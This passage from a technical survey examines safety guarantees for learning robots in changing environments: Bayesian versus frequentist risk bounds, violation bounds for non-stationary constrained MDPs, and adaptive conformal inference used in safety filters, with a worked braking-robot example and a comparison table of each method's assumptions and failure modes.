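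- **Early warning.** If a grip sensor catches nine out of ten spills before the robot steps on them, and the robot can then stop safely, the minimum falls from 0.3% to 0.03%.
- **A backup action** that is safe in both the old and the new environment, and that the robot can still reach after its next action.

### Bayesian and frequentist guarantees

"The risk is at most 2%" can mean two different things. A Bayesian guarantee averages over the environments in the prior:

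Σ P(θ) × P(violation | θ) ≤ δ.

A frequentist guarantee covers the actual environment, whichever it is, as long as it belongs to a stated class:

P(violation | θ) ≤ δ for every θ in the class.

Suppose a company supplies robots to many buildings and believes that 99% of the floors are dry and 1% are wet. A robot taking one step has a 1% chance of slipping on a dry floor and a 30% chance on a wet one. If each robot takes one step without testing the floor, the average risk is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30%, or 1.29%. The company can therefore promise a Bayesian risk below 2%, but a customer with a wet floor faces a risk of 30%. To promise that customer a risk of 2%, the company would have to make the robot test the floor first.

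The Bayesian guarantee also depends on the prior. If half the floors are actually wet, the average risk is 15.5%. If no environment is more than c times as common in reality as in the prior, the true average risk is at most c times the Bayesian limit δ, because every term in the sum grows by a factor of at most c. For a single environment with prior probability w, the bound is δ/w. To guarantee at most 5% risk on wet floors that have a prior probability of 1%, the company would need a Bayesian limit of 0.05%. If the prior gives an environment zero probability, the Bayesian limit does not restrict the risk there. For the same reason, the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues needs a cut-off tied to the true theory's prior probability.

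In a fixed environment, data gradually outweigh a poor prior, provided the prior has not ruled out the truth. Each time the environment changes, the prior matters again. After each spill, the robot goes back to its prior to predict how the new floor will behave, and it may get only a few observations before the next change.

The hazard rate is also part of the prior. If the designer assumes a rate of 1/1000, the minimum risk over 100 steps in the earlier example appears to be 2.9%, but if the true rate is 1/100, it is 19%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1/1000, the designer needs about 3,000 consecutive steps without a change, and the rate must stay constant throughout.

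Frequentist guarantees don't depend on a prior, but they require the true function to belong to an assumed class. For example, the Gaussian process bound with a drift term holds for every function whose complexity and change over time stay within assumed limits. If a spill causes more change than assumed, the bound is no longer guaranteed.

### What the theory of changing CMDPs bounds

A group of frequentist results concerns constrained Markov decision processes whose transitions, rewards and costs vary from one episode to the next. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, proved the first bounds for an agent that learns under such conditions. They write the constraint as a required minimum bₖ on the expected "utility" in episode k, which is a cost budget with the sign reversed. Over K episodes they measure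 dynamic regret, here against the best policy that meets each episode's constraint, and

violation = the positive part of Σ (bₖ − utility of the agent's policy).

The algorithm gives utility a weight μ. After each episode, it raises μ if the estimated utility was below the required level and lowers μ if the estimate was above it. It then shifts the policy towards actions with a high value of reward + μ × utility. At regular intervals it discards its old data and, on a separate schedule, resets the policy.

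For a finite set of states, and given a safety margin in every episode, the regret and the violation both satisfy the same bound with high probability:

Õ( |S|^(2/3) |A|^(1/3) ℓ^(5/2) K^(2/3) (B + B*)^(1/3) / κ ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ℓ is the number of steps in an episode. The variation budget B limits the total change in transitions, rewards and utilities, and B* limits the total change in the best policy from one episode to the next. In every episode, some policy exceeds the required utility by at least the margin κ. The designer has to know κ and upper limits on B and B*.

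If no such margin exists, the designer can instead supply a limit on how much the environment changes between one policy reset and the next. One setting then gives regret of order K^(2/3) and violation of order K^(5/6), while another accepts higher regret, of order K^(3/4), to reduce violation to the same order.

With a fixed budget, the K^(2/3) bound means the average violation per episode shrinks like K^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many episodes. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, the average may not shrink at all, as with the regret bound of Iten and colleagues.

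The size of the bound matters as well as its growth. For a floor of 100 tiles with four actions, 20 steps per episode, κ = 1 and B + B* = 1, the bound is about 61,000 × K^(2/3), leaving out constants and logarithms. Violations can never exceed 20 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until K reaches about 29 billion. The result describes how violations grow in the long run, but it is little use for setting a safety margin on a real robot.

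Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, obtained a bound of zero on the violation. Their method does not need a model of the transitions. For finite states its regret is

Õ( ℓ⁴ |S|^(1/2) |A|^(1/2) K^(4/5) B^(1/3) )

if the designer knows B. If not, a second algorithm tries different restart periods and learns which work best, and the exponent of K rises from 4/5 to 8/9.

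The zero comes from aiming higher than the constraint requires. If the required utility is 10, the agent might aim for 10.5, and the later surplus makes up for early shortfalls. The surplus has to stay below the available margin κ, and the algorithm's surplus shrinks only like K^(−1/5), so the theorem requires a large K. The stated condition is

K ≥ ( 16 √(|S| |A| ℓ⁶ ι³) / κ )⁵, with ι = 128 log( √(2|S||A|ℓ) K ),

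along with a second, usually milder condition. Even with two states, two actions, two steps per episode and κ = 1, this requires more than 10⁴⁰ episodes. The proof may be far more cautious than necessary, but nobody can use the theorem itself to certify a robot.

### Why a bounded total permits bad episodes

The violation measures used by Ding and Lavaei and by Wei and colleagues both let episodes under budget offset episodes over budget. Suppose an agent has a cost budget of 5 per episode, and its cost is 4 in each of the first 99 episodes and 100 in the last. The total cost is 496 against a combined budget of 500, so the net violation is zero, even though the last episode's cost was 20 times its budget.

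Ding and Lavaei guarantee safety only "in the long run" and say that the policy may violate the constraint in individual episodes. Their example is an energy system where supply has to balance demand over time. If the system has storage, a surplus on Monday can cover a shortage on Tuesday, but a robot that falls down the stairs can't undo the damage by walking carefully afterwards.

Later work counts only the shortfalls, which gives a violation of 95 instead of zero in the example. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) uses this stricter measure and criticizes Wei and colleagues for allowing cancellation and requiring many episodes. But it measures regret against the best single policy for the whole period, which is an easier target than the best policy for each episode. On a floor that alternates between dry and wet, that single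 policy might be a compromise gait that suits neither surface.

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also counts only shortfalls, and points out that a bound on the net total does not ensure reasonably safe policies during learning. But a bound on the sum of shortfalls does not limit how large each one is or when it occurs. If the sum grows like K^(2/3) over K episodes, it may reach 10,000 units after a million episodes. That allows a shortfall of one unit in each of 10,000 episodes, or of 20 units in each of 500, and all 500 could come directly after changes in the environment.

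The way these algorithms explore is also a concern. After Ding and Lavaei's agent resets its policy, it chooses actions uniformly at random for the next episode. Both algorithms also add a bonus to the estimated utility of actions with little data, so they treat unfamiliar actions as safe until they have evidence otherwise. This optimism helps to prove the bounds, but it is dangerous for the same reason as in Iten and colleagues' algorithms, and it returns after every restart.

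Recent results show why extra assumptions are needed. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) studies a problem without states, in which an agent chooses between actions whose costs and constraints change. It reports the best possible growth rates for regret and violation that do not require knowing the amount of change in advance, but notes that no useful worst-case bound on dynamic regret exists without further assumptions. If the best action can switch unpredictably every time, the past does not help the agent choose. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) aims for zero violation in a similar problem, provided the constraints change slowly. According to *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), earlier work shows that an agent with known safe actions can meet limits at each step with high probability, but bounds only the accumulated violation when no safe policy is known.

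### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction sets an error bound from past errors, and fails after a change because the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a correction after each prediction. The designer picks a target miss rate α, such as 10%. The method keeps a working rate αₜ, and uses as its bound the past error that a fraction 1 − αₜ of the errors do not exceed. After seeing the outcome, it sets

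αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the actual error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, each success raises the working rate by 0.5 percentage points, which narrows the bound slightly. Each miss lowers it by 4.5 points, which widens the bound. Below zero, the bound is unlimited.

The robot brakes 75 cm before an obstacle. Its model predicts that from 1.5 metres per second it will stop with 19 cm to spare, and the robot drives only if this margin exceeds the error bound. Its 1,000 past prediction errors on the dry floor are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cm. Then the floor gets wet, and the true stopping distance is 84 cm longer than predicted.

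| Stop | Floor | Working rate | Error bound | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | 10.0% | 9.0 cm | 4 cm | Stops in time |
| 2 | Wet | 10.5% | 9.0 cm | 84 cm | Collision |
| 3 | Wet | 6.0% | 9.4 cm | 84 cm | Collision |
| 4 | Wet | 1.5% | 9.9 cm | 84 cm | Collision |
| 5 | Wet | −3.0% | Unlimited | None | Does not drive |

The robot collides three times before the method stops it. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. With that step size and a starting working rate of 10%, the bound would become unlimited after 23 misses in a row.

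While the robot is stopped, its unlimited bound always counts as a success, so the working rate rises by 0.5 percentage points each round, even though the robot learns nothing. After seven rounds, the rate is 0.5% and the bound returns to about 10 cm, because three large errors among a thousand small ones are too few to affect it. Unless the model has meanwhile learned from the collisions, the robot drives into the obstacle again.

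None of this contradicts the theorem, which holds for every possible sequence of data:

| share of misses in T predictions − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η ) / (Tη).

For the braking robot, the right side is 19/T, so over 1,000 stops it will miss between 8.1% and 11.9% of the time. The proof uses only the fact that the working rate cannot drift far below 0 or above 1, which forces the miss rate toward its target in the long run. Misses can still cluster right after every change. Coverage of 90% also doesn't guarantee a useful bound, since a bound that is unlimited nine times out of ten and impossible to satisfy the tenth time would achieve it with no information about the floor.

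Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election. Coverage stayed close to 90%, whereas with a fixed rate it strayed far from that level, for instance during the 2008 financial crisis. But they averaged the stock results over windows of 500 trading days, so ten misses in a row would change the average by only two percentage points. The test supports the long-run claim, but the averaging could easily hide a short failure after a shock.

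They also prove a result about single predictions. It is closer to a Bayesian guarantee because it averages over an assumed random model of how the environment changes. Suppose the ideal working rate jumps by 10 percentage points at each change, changes happen once in 100 steps, and the other constants are favourable. With the best step size, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the actual and target miss rates is then at most about 21 percentage points. This bound averages over both calm periods and changes, so the gap just after a change may be larger.

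*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says that the assumptions behind this earlier result cannot reasonably be expected to hold in practice. It drops them, bounds coverage over shorter periods, and adapts to the speed of change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past errors to react sooner, but its coverage theorem still applies only to the long run. Neither method can widen its prediction bounds in response to a change until after the first bad prediction.

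### Conformal bounds in safe control

The shield by Kwon and colleagues and several newer systems use adaptive conformal bounds. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) object in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* that the standard rule reacts the same way to a near miss and a disaster. In their version, a miss that breaks the safety limit counts as 1 + βc instead of 1, where c is the damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is a setting. With β = 5 and c = 0.5, the braking robot's first collision would lower its working rate from 10.5% to −6.5%, so the robot would stop after one collision instead of three.

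Wu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most α and the average damage is at most α/β. The proof assumes that some action always passes the safety test, and they expect a backup such as emergency braking to provide one. In one simulation where the dynamics changed, both their method and the standard rule left the safe set, but their method recovered after one violation, while the standard rule had ten.

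In a task where a weak car has to climb a hill, the new rule cut violations from 5.98% of steps to 1.53% at a target of 10%. Part of this reduction may come from the new rule being stricter overall. With a target of 1%, the standard rule had 0.89% violations, less damage, and slightly better task performance than the new rule with its 10% target. Comparing the rules at equal task performance would show more clearly what the damage term adds.

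*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a filter that gives every proposed action a learned safety score. When recent scores have been too optimistic, the filter increases its allowance for error, so the task policy's action needs a higher score to be used. If the score is too low, the filter switches to a backup policy, which the method does not certify as safe. The theorem limits the long-run share of steps at which the score is too optimistic by more than the allowance. Huriot and colleagues call this a "soft" guarantee.

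In a simulated driving task with camera images, the average number of unsafe steps per 1,000 fell from 287.2 without a filter to 140.1 with a fixed threshold and 19.9 with an adaptive one. The number of goals reached fell from 5.92 to 1.16 and 0.80, so most of the lost performance came from adding a filter, whether fixed or adaptive. But a step counted as unsafe if the learned score was negative, whether or not the car hit anything, so if the score was wrong, both the filter and the evaluation could miss a real danger. In another test, random disturbances affected a car's speed and steering at every step. The adaptive filter again had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed one, but the test did not include a sudden change after a calm period.

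Some papers claim more than the long-run theorem supports. In *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) combine adaptive conformal bounds with a control barrier function and an approximate Gaussian process. They state that the barrier condition holds with probability at least 1 − α at each step. Their proof applies a guarantee from split conformal prediction to the adaptive method. That guarantee requires exchangeable errors, but they adopted the adaptive method because the errors may not be exchangeable. Without another assumption, the adaptive method guarantees coverage only on average over many steps.

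### The guarantees compared

The table includes methods from earlier sections for comparison. "High probability" refers to the failure rate that the designer chooses.

| Method | What it bounds | Period | Main assumptions | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only actions that are safe in every listed environment | Harm | Every step | The list is complete and the worst cases are correct | An unlisted environment, such as ice |
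| TVSafeOpt | Choice of unsafe settings | All time steps, with high probability | Correct limits on change and complexity; suitable kernel | A jump larger than the assumed limit |
| Gaussian process bound with drift | Error of the learned model, not harm | Each episode, with high probability | Suitable kernel; known limits on complexity and change | More change than assumed; the bound is often too wide to use |
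| Leung and Paré's barrier filter | Leaving the safe set | All time, with a probability under the belief | Correct prior; fixed dynamics; a safe command always exists | A change in the dynamics or a wrong prior |
| Harm bound of Bengio and colleagues | Underestimates of harm | All steps, with high probability | The true theory has enough prior probability | A change that no theory includes |
| Ni and Kamgarpour's policy mixing | Expected cost | Each episode, with high probability | Real task resembles training tasks and stays fixed | A change after the agent has come to trust a policy |
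| Ding and Lavaei | Net violation and dynamic regret | Sum over all episodes, with high probability | Known limits on change, plus a known margin or limits for each period | Steady change; permits bad episodes |
| Wei and colleagues | Expected net violation | Sum over a huge number of episodes | A safety margin in every episode; limited total change | Too few episodes; permits bad episodes |
| Split conformal prediction | Chance that the next error exceeds the bound | One prediction | Exchangeable errors | Any change that affects the errors |
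| Gibbs and Candès | Share of errors that exceed the bound | Long run | The agent sees the outcome of each prediction | Missing outcomes; permits clusters of misses after a change |
| Wu and colleagues | Share of steps with a violation, and average damage | Long run | Some action always passes the safety test | No working backup; permits violations after a change |
| Huriot and colleagues | Share of steps with an overly optimistic safety score | Long run | The learned score reflects real danger | A wrong score or an unsafe backup |
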